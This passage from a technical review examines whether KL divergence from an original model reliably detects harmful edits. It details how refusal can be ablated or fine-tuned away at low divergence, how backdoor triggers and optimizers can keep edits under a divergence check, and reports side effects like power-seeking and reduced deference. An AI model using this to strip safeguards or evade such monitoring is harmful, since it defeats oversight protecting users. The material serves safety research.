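| w₁ rises by 0.4 | 0.02 nats | 60% on nearly every prompt |
| w₂ rises by 0.4 | 0.000002 nats | 60% on 1 prompt in 10,000 |
| w₂ rises by 4 | about 0.0001 nats | 98% on 1 prompt in 10,000 |

If the tester's sample contains no prompt with x₂ = 1, the second weight can change by any amount and the measured divergence stays at zero. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the last row uses the exact formula.

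A real test leaves many more directions free. The model that Latif and colleagues retrained has 3.09 billion weights and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. First-token distributions on 100 prompts contain about 15 million probabilities, so F can give weight to at most 15 million independent directions, less than 1% of the total. Most of the free directions presumably have no interesting effect, and ordinary training doesn't target the harmful ones, but a low reading can't rule out movement along them.

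*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same approximation in terms of outputs. For a small edit, the divergence is about half the variance of the change in log-probability, with each output weighted by its original probability. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, log-probabilities typically change by about 0.2, so the probabilities change by roughly a fifth.

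Because divergence is quadratic in step size, the total divergence after many small steps can also exceed the sum of the divergences measured at each step. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the example of a model that takes K equal steps in one direction. The divergence between consecutive models stays the same, while the divergence from the starting model grows with K². With 100 steps of 0.0001 nats each, the per-step divergences sum to 0.01 nats, but the divergence from the starting model is 1 nat.

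### A limit that holds under one prompt format

F also depends on the format of the prompts, and Latif and colleagues apply this point to safety training in small open models tuned for reasoning. They first measured how often released models gave harmful help on two public sets of harmful requests, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with another language model as judge. Qwen3 models can use the same weights either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first. At all four sizes, a larger share of answers was unsafe with reasoning switched on.

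| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the largest model could plausibly be due to chance. The weights never changed, so these differences come from the mode alone, and a safety measurement in one mode may not apply to the other. In the OLMo 3 family, the final reasoning model also gave more unsafe answers than the final chat model (7.6% versus 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 15.3% versus 9.8% on AILuminate). Those two models had different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

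Latif and colleagues then tried to make the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B safer. During training, they added a system message to each prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed the message during testing because people who download an open model may not use one. They compared GRPO, with a KL penalty toward the original model, against evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. They ran evolution strategies with and without an anchor that pulls the weights back toward their original values.

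| Model | Unsafe responses | Correct on 200 math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |

Only the anchored version was clearly safer than the original. GRPO earned the highest training reward with the safety message present but showed no detectable improvement without it. The mean divergence logged during its training stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but Latif and colleagues point out that the penalty applied only to prompts with the safety message. The training run therefore didn't limit divergence in plain chat, which would be needed to limit how much behavior can change there. A direction in weight space that has little effect when the prompt includes an instruction to refuse may have a large effect without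 that instruction.

Even with the message present, the logged figure put only a loose limit on how much behavior could change. Replies were about 770 tokens long, so 0.0019 nats per token adds up to roughly 1.5 nats per reply. Under Pinsker's inequality, that allows the rate of a behavior to shift by as much as 85 percentage points. The logged figure was also not an exact measure of KL divergence, because the sampling settings did not match the distributions being compared.

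The experiment did not find a model that became less safe in plain chat while its logged divergence stayed low. It supports the narrower claim that the log could not have ruled one out. The GRPO model did solve ten fewer math problems, mostly because it failed to reach a final answer, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

The anchor penalizes movement in all weight directions equally, which amounts to replacing F with the identity matrix, so it does not depend on prompts. With the other settings held fixed, it lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points. However, Latif and colleagues trained each version only once and used the same judge model to score both training and testing. Their theory derives a limit on unsafe behavior from a limit on weight movement, but the derivation depends on a constant that they did not estimate. Awasthi and colleagues' experiments also give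 reason for caution, because large spillover persisted even when the weights stayed close to their original values.

### A budget in the hands of an optimizer

In an online exchange about deploying powerful AI gradually, one participant suggested raising the permitted KL divergence from a known-safe model a little at a time. Another doubted that such a limit would be enough. It might stop an attacker who changes the model at random, but an attacker who optimizes could search for an unsafe model within the limit. Every safe model may have an unsafe one nearby if only a small part of the unsafe model's behavior is dangerous.

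Suppose an edit is allowed a reverse divergence of 0.1 nats per response, and the original model performs some act with a probability of one in a million. If the edit spreads its changes evenly over all outputs, log-probabilities typically move by about 0.45, and the act's probability rises to around 1.6 in a million at most. An edit that concentrates all of the allowed divergence on the act can raise its probability to about 1.2%. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes combining a possibly harmful model with a harmless one under this kind of limit, and acknowledges that the probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the divergence allowed.

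*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives the minimum reverse divergence needed to edit a model so that it produces only responses from a chosen set. If the original model produces a response from that set with probability α, the minimum is −ln α. The paper uses this result to keep only safe responses, but the result holds for any set. For a model that complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, the minimum for an edit that makes it always comply is 3.0 nats per response, or 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens.

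In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied how an optimizer behaves under a small divergence limit. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a text conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The same model without this training played the student. When the teacher said nothing, the student gave neutral replies, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher's total reverse divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens, an average of at most 0.08 nats per token.

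With a total divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Most of the divergence came early, as it switched to silence, and staying silent then added very little. With 10 nats it went silent less reliably. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 88.7% of pairs. The conversations were short and the harm was trivial, but the experiment tests the per-token average directly. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell. Silence remained about as frequent under the smaller budget and became more frequent under the larger one. They advise people who fine-tune models to think in terms of total divergence.

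Their theory deals with an idealized original model that imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction. In a situation it has never seen, this model assigns some probability to the people behaving in a new way, and more to simple behaviors than to complicated ones. An optimizer can therefore wait for an unfamiliar situation and then switch to a simple, high-reward strategy. The resulting divergence from the original model depends on the length of the program needed to describe the switch, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to exhibit this failure in full.

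### What the inequality still guarantees

None of these cases contradicts Pinsker's inequality. Someone who trusts divergence as a warning sign can reply that the tester averaged over the wrong things, and that a more suitable measurement would have been large.

| Change | Usual reading | Reading that reflects the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats on 1 prompt in 100,000 | 0.0002 nats, averaged over prompts | 20 nats on the prompt with the trigger |
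| 5 nats at 1 token of 500 | 0.01 nats, averaged over tokens | 5 nats for the response |
| Harmful act from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand | 0.001 or 0.006 nats, averaged over outputs | A log-ratio of 6.9 for the act |
| 55/45 to 45/55 under greedy decoding | 0.02 nats, between sampling distributions | Infinite, between the choices the models make |

This reply works well for the second and fourth rows. A tester can add up divergences over a response, or compare models under the decoding method that users will get. The reply is harder to apply to the other two rows, because the tester has to know which prompt or act to examine.

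Despite their criticism, Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence against a common alternative, total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. A limit on total variation distance lets an optimizer give some probability to an act that the original model would never perform. A finite reverse KL divergence rules this out, because an act with zero probability under the original model must keep zero probability. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, so in practice this protection is a matter of degree.

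The arithmetic also doesn't show how often real edits take these routes. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, mean divergence and changed decisions rose and fell together across 256 variants, which would be unlikely if ordinary fine-tuning regularly had effects that the test didn't cover. Confidence in a low reading should depend partly on how the edit was made. An editor who tries many candidates and keeps those with low divergence, as Arditi and colleagues did, is optimizing under a limit on divergence, whatever the intention.

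## The view that divergence works if it is measured on sensitive inputs

Usama and Qadir's survey of public models contained no harmful requests. Some researchers address gaps like this by measuring KL divergence, or a closely related quantity, where the unwanted behavior would appear. They have to choose the prompts, the token positions and the statistic, and a poor choice of any one can make a large change look small.

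### Prompts that could bring out the behavior

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model more willing to answer harmful requests, and some harmless examples do this far more than others. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those examples before training. They computed the direction from a model's average activations on replies that refuse harmful requests to its average activations on replies that comply, then ranked training examples by how far each would push the model in that direction. To test the ranking, they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The table gives the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

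| Model and dataset | Original model | After low-risk examples | After high-risk examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 5.9% | 0.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 5.9% | 1.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 7.9% | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 7.9% | 1.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 10.7% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 10.7% | 8.3% | 83.0% |

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the KL divergence from the original model at each token, using the same harmful requests. The divergence was very small for models fine-tuned on low-risk examples and large for those fine-tuned on high-risk examples, especially at the start of the reply. Divergence on harmful prompts therefore separated the safer edits from the more dangerous ones, even though all the training data looked harmless.

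The experiment did not measure divergence on neutral prompts, so it can't show that such a measurement would have missed the difference. *SAVeR²* compares the two kinds of prompt for a single model, whose divergence was high on safety prompts and low on general ones.

If divergence on sensitive prompts reveals a change, a penalty on it during training might prevent one. A team of researchers tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice. As a controlled test of narrow learning, they wanted the model to pick up the bad advice and still behave well on every other subject. They also had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies, and they compared seven ways of using such data. Some methods mixed the examples into the training set or trained on them as preferences. Others kept internal activations near their original values, or removed the part of each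 weight update that lay along the gradient from the examples. The simplest method added a KL penalty to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\,D_{KL}\big(Q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here A is the set of alignment examples, P is the original model, Q is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The KL penalty gave the best combination of narrow learning and good behavior elsewhere, but with every method, better protection meant worse performance on the task. Mixing in the examples prevented broad misalignment only when they had so much weight that the model learned the task less well.

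The quality of the examples may explain part of the KL penalty's advantage. The examples came from a dataset of preferred and rejected replies, and the team later noted that some preferred replies were good only in comparison with the rejected ones. A model that imitates such replies can learn their faults, whereas the KL penalty only keeps the model near its original predictions.

The team's second experiment shows how much the choice of prompts matters. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user was right whenever they proposed an answer. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong, including on questions about capital cities and medicine. Examples of correcting a user about greatest common divisors reduced this tendency on the same kind of problem, but examples about more distant subjects did not. The results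 varied a lot between runs.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a penalty that tightens only when a probe of the model's activations, or another language model, scores a training batch as risky. Across five models, this reduced the rate of harmful replies after harmful fine-tuning from about 97% to between 1% and 9%. The method still needs a detector that recognizes the relevant kind of harm.

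### The tokens where a reply is decided

Safety training seems to affect some parts of a reply much more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) had a model with its safeguards removed write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. They then ran the same answers through a safety-trained chat model and the pretrained model it came from, and computed the KL divergence between the two at each token.

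For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, divergence between the chat and pretrained models was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mainly changed how the models began their replies. In this test, low divergence late in a harmful answer was a bad sign, because it meant that safety training had hardly changed how the model would continue once such an answer was under way.

The opening tokens also strongly affected the rest of the reply. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why training mainly changes the predictions of the opening tokens. If the earlier tokens already largely determine how a reply continues, the later predictions have small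 gradients with respect to the weights, so training changes them little.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. Six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. This time they measured divergence along replies that the fine-tuned model generated, and again it was largest at the first few tokens.

They used this pattern to design a training loss that protects the opening of a reply. Let r be the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to a training token and the probability that the original model gives it. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the log-probability of every training token with equal weight. The new loss multiplies each push by

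$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r^{\beta_t}}$$

where t is the token's position. The weight is 1 at the start of training and falls as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When the third token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is 0.02, while a token at position 50 with the same increase still has a weight of 0.89. The model can therefore learn new content without learning to open its replies very differently. The loss is not itself a KL divergence, but it can be derived from a reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty at each position.

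The table shows the rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and with the constrained loss. Before fine-tuning, the rate was below 2% for both models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
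| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Math word problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

On the three harmless tasks, the constraint usually lowered performance by less than two points. The exception was Llama 2 on math, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Later work confirms that the opening of a reply matters but finds relevant changes elsewhere too. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its safe original and a deliberately degraded version. The fine-tuned model shifted from the original toward the degraded version most strongly in the first few tokens, but also at some middle and late ones. When they excluded the first five tokens of each reply from training, the model became safer but less useful than after ordinary fine-tuning.

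Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, selected tokens by identity instead of position. They found the 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", whose probability on harmful prompts increased most between a pretrained Qwen model and its safety-trained version. Making these tokens more likely at every step reduced the pretrained model's harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens had a smaller effect, raising the rate to 41.5%.

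Wang and colleagues then applied a KL penalty to such tokens throughout the reply. They report that a penalty over the whole vocabulary either protected safety too weakly or stopped the model from learning its task. But automatic selection can fail. When *SafeSteer* (2026) applied a similar procedure to Llama 3 8B, the procedure mostly selected line breaks and other formatting.

The decisive tokens come later in some newer models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. Divergence between the safety-trained and untrained versions grows during the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. In *SAVeR²*, divergence on safety prompts stays high throughout the response. A tester who measured only the first five tokens would miss much of the change in either model.

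Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give an example of a misleading token in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They trained Qwen3 0.6B in two ways to keep a password secret. One method directly minimized the probability of revealing it, and the other trained the model so that a small test would accurately forecast its worst leaks. They measured each model's divergence from the original on 256 ordinary prompts, at the first token the model generated. Under the default chat template, that token opens the model's reasoning block, and the original model generates it with a probability of 0.999. They later measured divergence at the first token of the reply, with reasoning switched off.

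| Where they measured divergence | Forecast training | Direct training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template token that opens the reasoning block | 0.0064 nats | 0.95 nats | 149 |
| First token of the reply | 1.35 nats | 2.44 nats | 1.8 |

Forecast training seemed to have left the model almost unchanged when divergence was measured at the template token. At the first token of the reply, the divergence was large enough that, by Pinsker's inequality, the share of replies that begin in a given way could have changed by up to 82 percentage points.

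The template reading contained some information. With reasoning on, models from forecast training answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while those from direct training answered 0 to 9 normally. But the template reading poorly reflected how the models behaved with reasoning off, the setting Schwarzer and Niekum had trained them in.

A penalty at the wrong token can fail in the same way. In their first experiments on toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum penalized divergence at the template token, and both training methods ruined the models' replies. They later moved the penalty to the first token of the reply and also used a gentler version of forecast training. The resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Because they made both changes at once, moving the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. Even these models diverged 1,300 times as much at the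 first token of the reply (0.052 nats) as at the template token (0.00004 nats).

### Limiting the failure rate

Mean degradation can be low while some prompts fail, even if every prompt in the sample is sensitive. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this in *Beyond Average Safety*. They assume that degradation on a safety prompt is never negative, limit its mean to μ, and count anything above τ as a failure. Any share of prompts smaller than μ/τ can then fail, because degradation can be just above τ on those prompts and zero on the rest. If the mean is limited to 0.1 nats and the threshold is 1 nat, nearly 10% of prompts can fail. By Markov's inequality, no more than 10% can, but that limit may be too loose for safety.

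In their method, Entesari and Fazlyab measure degradation as the rise in a model's loss on a fixed safe answer to each prompt. Unlike KL divergence, this can be negative. Large improvements on some prompts can therefore cancel out failures on others, and a limit on the mean then puts no limit on the failure rate. They replace it with a limit on the failure rate itself:

$$\Pr(\Delta\ell\le\tau)\ge 1-\alpha$$

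Here Δℓ is the rise in loss, and α is the share of prompts allowed to exceed τ. In the main experiments τ was 0.1 and α was 5%. Whenever an ordinary training step would break the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the step within it, as estimated from a small batch of safety examples.

Counting failures gives no gradient to train on, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with the average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δℓ − 0.1)), which is never smaller than the failure rate. With these settings, the expression simplifies to 10 max(0, Δℓ). The training constraint is therefore a strict limit of 0.005 nats on the mean rise in loss, with improvements counted as zero. When the constraint holds, at most 5% of the safety examples fail, but the experiments don't show that limiting failures works better than limiting a mean in which improvements can't offset failures.

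They tested the method by fine-tuning three safety-trained models on tasks in which half the training examples were harmful. A classifier then judged the models' replies to 700 other harmful prompts. The results for Qwen3.5 4B on math problems were as follows:

| Method | Harmful replies | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before task fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
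| SafeGrad, which uses a KL-based safety gradient | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Failure-rate constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harmful replies near their earlier level but removed most of the gain in accuracy. The loss was much smaller on the two classification tasks.

Results for the worst prompts were mixed. For Qwen3.5 9B, the classifier's 90th-percentile harm score was between 0.82 and 0.86 with the constraint, compared with 0.78 before fine-tuning, and two other methods did better. The reference model also limits what such a constraint can achieve. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 78.6% of the prompts before the task fine-tuning, and the constraint kept the rate near that level.

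### Changes that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to know in advance which inputs are sensitive. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Gemma to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 82.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 2.0% of those without it, almost the same as the original model's 1.8%. A safety test that used only requests without the trigger would have missed nearly all of the change.

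The constrained loss reduced the rate with the trigger to 1.9%. Nobody had to identify the trigger, because the loss applied to every training example, including those that contained it. This helps a company that fine-tunes models for customers and controls the training loss, but someone who receives a finished model still has to guess the trigger.

People who edit traits have a similar problem even when nobody has hidden anything. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured how the others changed. They used system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the intended change.

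Some side effects of fine-tuning would have been hard to guess. Making models more cooperative raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and their punitiveness by 0.62. Training them toward virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Models trained to claim they were sentient often became more power-seeking. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, but these effects appeared in all three models.

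Predictions of fine-tuning's side effects from descriptions of the traits were weak. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of at most 0.35 with the actual side effects, and forecasts from correlations between human personality traits reached 0.32. The side effects of the same fine-tuning in other models were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, then measuring its other traits, gave a correlation of 0.58.

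Studies that steer activations directly have found similar connections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that the internal direction for giving in to a user is aligned with the direction for accepting good evidence, to a degree that depends on the model and task. Steering a model away from giving in can therefore make it worse at accepting a valid correction.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), edits aimed at five different traits all mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. Even the edit aimed at deference had this effect, cutting questions to the user from 78% of the model's tool calls to 16%.

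The side effects of an edit depend on the editing method as well as the trait being edited. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares two ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B away from one kind of hallucination, and finds that one reduced a second kind while the other made it worse.

### A fixed panel of other traits

An editor can reduce the guesswork by choosing a broad set of prompts before making the edit and using it to test every version. Hunter and colleagues' test set is a possible template. It has at least 100 questions for each of 24 traits, and the researchers replaced questions whose answers also affected the scores for other traits. A language model first judges whether a reply gives any evidence about the trait, then scores the trait from 0 to 100.

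The editor could use the same panel to measure divergence. For each prompt, the editor would sample several replies from the edited model, compute the reverse KL divergence at every token, and sum the values over each reply. The average of these sums estimates the divergence over whole responses, so it accounts for how the tokens sampled early in a reply affect the divergence at later ones.

Ideally, the editor would report the results separately for each trait, because a pooled mean can hide a large divergence on one of them. If an edit causes a divergence of 2.4 nats on one trait's prompts and none on the prompts for the other 23 traits, the pooled mean is only 0.1 nats. The editor should also report the share of prompts whose divergence exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. If none of 100 prompts exceeds it, up to about 3% of similar prompts could still do so, at 95% confidence.

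KL divergence does not show the direction of a change, as Qi and colleagues note about their own curves, so the editor would also need the panel's trait scores.

A control edit would help too. Hunter and colleagues found that models change in characteristic ways whichever trait the training targets, a pattern they call drift. An editor could train a second model for an unrelated trait, with the same method and amount of data, to see how much of the divergence comes from fine-tuning in general.

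Before training, the editor could instruct the original model to show the intended trait and see which other trait scores change. The panel should include more questions on those traits but keep the rest, because a correlation of 0.58 leaves many side effects unpredicted. The prompts should also cover the formats users will encounter, including reasoning switched on and off, since Latif and colleagues found different rates of unsafe answers in the two modes.

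Finally, the editor should reserve part of the panel and not use it for training or for choosing between candidate edits. A KL penalty on panel prompts lowers divergence on those prompts by design, and the experiment with greatest common divisors showed that the protection may not extend to other subjects. The reserved prompts should therefore cover some traits that are absent from the rest of the panel.

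## Removing refusal: how far the output distribution moves

Removing refusal is one of the most direct tests of these views, because a tester can count refusals on harmful requests and separately measure how far the model's predictions have moved on everything else. The dispute is about whether refusals can disappear while predictions on neutral inputs stay nearly unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues produced the original evidence using 13 open chat models of the time, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They scored replies to 100 harmful requests by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by using a classifier to label each reply safe or unsafe. They used both methods because a model can drop the stock phrases and still produce nothing harmful, or open with an apology and then comply. In Llama-3 8B, refusal phrases almost disappeared, and the share of safe replies fell from 97% to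 15%.

Predictions on harmless material moved much less. Llama-3 8B's loss on web text barely changed, and its loss on the original model's replies to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.213. Across the 13 models, this increase ranged from 0.003 to 0.068 nats per token, with a median of 0.015. On a random sample of harmless instructions, Llama-3 8B gave nearly the same replies before and after the edit, often word for word.

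The edited model would still write a refusal when a user asked it to repeat one, so the edit had not simply blocked the words. When asked which of five requests it would reject, it picked the same three as the original model, though its reasons made little sense. This was a single example, but it suggests that an edited model's answers about its own behavior can be misleading.

For Llama 2 7B, how much the edit reduced refusal depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to be safe. On a second set of harmful requests, the edited model complied 22.6% of the time with this prompt in place and 79.9% of the time without it. The choice of system prompt made little difference for the edited Qwen models.

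### Why harmless prompts barely move

Let x be one of the model's internal activations and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Directional ablation replaces x with

$$x' = x-(r\cdot x)\,r$$

The activation therefore moves by exactly |r·x|, the size of its component along r. This component is large for harmful requests and small for harmless ones, so the edit moves activations much further on harmful requests. Because KL divergence is quadratic for small changes, a component a fifth as large should give very roughly a twenty-fifth of the divergence.

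Another way to stop refusals is to subtract a fixed multiple of r from every activation. Suppose harmful prompts have a component of 10 along r and harmless prompts a component of 1. Subtracting the difference of 9 gives harmful prompts a component of 1, so the model treats them as harmless. But it also moves harmless prompts from 1 to −8, far outside their normal range. Ablation moves both to 0, shifting harmless prompts by only 1. Arditi and colleagues plotted activations from Gemma 7B and found this pattern.

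The explanation works only if harmless prompts have a small component along r, which isn't guaranteed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* notes that the average activation on harmless prompts also has a component along this direction, so ablation removes something those prompts normally have. It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" to describe what it does, and say that it might represent a concept such as harm or danger. If so, removing it could affect any prompt where danger matters, including prompts the model would never have refused.

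### The same loss of refusal at different divergences

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with subtraction and with fine-tuning on 243 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B.

| Edit | Replies with a refusal phrase | Safe replies | Loss on web text | Loss on an instruction dataset | Loss on the original model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
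| None | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 1% | 16% | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

All three edits removed nearly all refusals, but perplexity on web text rose by 1.4% with ablation, 3.5% with fine-tuning and 13% with subtraction. On the original model's replies, where the rise in loss comes closest to a KL divergence, loss rose about 14 times as much with subtraction as with ablation. The ratio was at least six in all 13 models.

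Divergence on neutral inputs is therefore almost useless for measuring how much refusal an edit has removed. People who treat divergence as a warning sign can accept this, since they use it to detect other changes, and by that standard ablation seems to have the smallest side effects of the three edits. But without benchmark scores for the other two, we can't tell from these figures whether higher divergence came with more damage to other behavior.

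A tester who relied on the instruction dataset would have badly misjudged the edits. On its human-oriented text, ablation looks like the worst edit and fine-tuning looks like an improvement. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model did well because another chat model had written its training examples in a style similar to the dataset's. Subtraction left the loss unchanged at 1.912, even though it more than doubled the loss on the original model's own replies.

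### What later work confirmed and revised

Other researchers have reproduced the loss of refusal in newer models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), ablation cut the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.98 to zero in Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.85 to 0.04 in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

The effect also crosses languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing a direction derived only from the English prompts greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in languages where the models had previously refused reliably. Yoruba was different because the models' safety training had barely reached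 it. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Testing an edited model only in English would therefore miss most of the change in its behavior.

Models have mostly kept their general knowledge after the edit. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six newer models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. After ablation, five models' scores changed by 0.7 points or less, and Qwen3 32B's fell by 2.1 points. Removing a random direction instead changed no score by more than 0.6 points.

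Reasoning models are an exception. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from four models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their value before the edit. They conclude that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability. The original result may therefore describe a kind of chat model more than refusal in general.

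Later work has also revised the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing average activations. In every model they tested, they found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. They also found independent directions, meaning that removing one hardly affects how strongly the others appear in the activations. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to remove refusal, but many different edits can do this, and their side effects differ.

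### A low reading that the editors required

The divergence on harmless prompts was low partly because Arditi and colleagues selected for it. For each model, they tested many candidate directions on 32 harmless prompts and discarded those with a divergence above 0.1 nats. Among the candidates that met this limit and two other conditions, they chose the one that suppressed refusal most. The chosen directions had divergences between 0.014 and 0.092 nats.

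These readings show that each model had at least one candidate direction that removed refusal at low divergence, but not that removing refusal usually has little effect on outputs for harmless prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the selection on Qwen2.5 7B and found only one direction that met the conditions. For many of their models, most candidates exceeded the limit on side effects.

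The claim that refusal can vanish at low divergence still holds, because one example is enough to support it. But a measure used to select an edit is weak evidence about that edit's other effects. An edit will pass whether it disturbs nothing else or disturbs something the 32 prompts don't cover. With so few prompts, some candidates will also pass by chance, especially near the limit. Gemma 7B, at 0.091 nats, and Llama 2 13B, at 0.092, might well have exceeded 0.1 on new prompts.

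Even Llama-3 8B's divergence of 0.064 nats allows an 18-percentage-point change in how often replies open in a particular way. The loss figures are better evidence that little else changed, because Arditi and colleagues did not use them to select the edit.

Later refusal-removal studies also commonly screen on KL divergence; Wang and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 0.2 nats. A measure used for screening may retain little information about changes in ability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that across 56 edited models, the first-token divergence used for selection had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the change in benchmark scores. Divergence over whole replies to a separate set of harmless prompts had a correlation of −0.48, so models that had moved further by this measure tended to lose more ability. Selection may explain only part of the difference, because the second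 measure also covers many more tokens.

### How large the divergence was on harmful prompts

Arditi and colleagues measured KL divergence where no change was likely. Their published scores show that it would have been large on harmful prompts, at least for the first token of the reply.

Each model in the study tends to begin its refusals with the same one or two tokens. Arditi and colleagues summed the probabilities of those tokens and converted the sum to log-odds. They discarded any harmful prompt on which the original model gave these tokens a probability below one half. With the refusal direction removed, the log-odds for Llama-3 8B averaged −9.7 on the harmful validation prompts, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 17,000.

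This is enough to calculate a minimum divergence. Sort the possible first tokens into refusal tokens and all others. If the original probability of a refusal token is at least one half and the log-odds after the edit are s, with s below zero, the two-bin inequality gives

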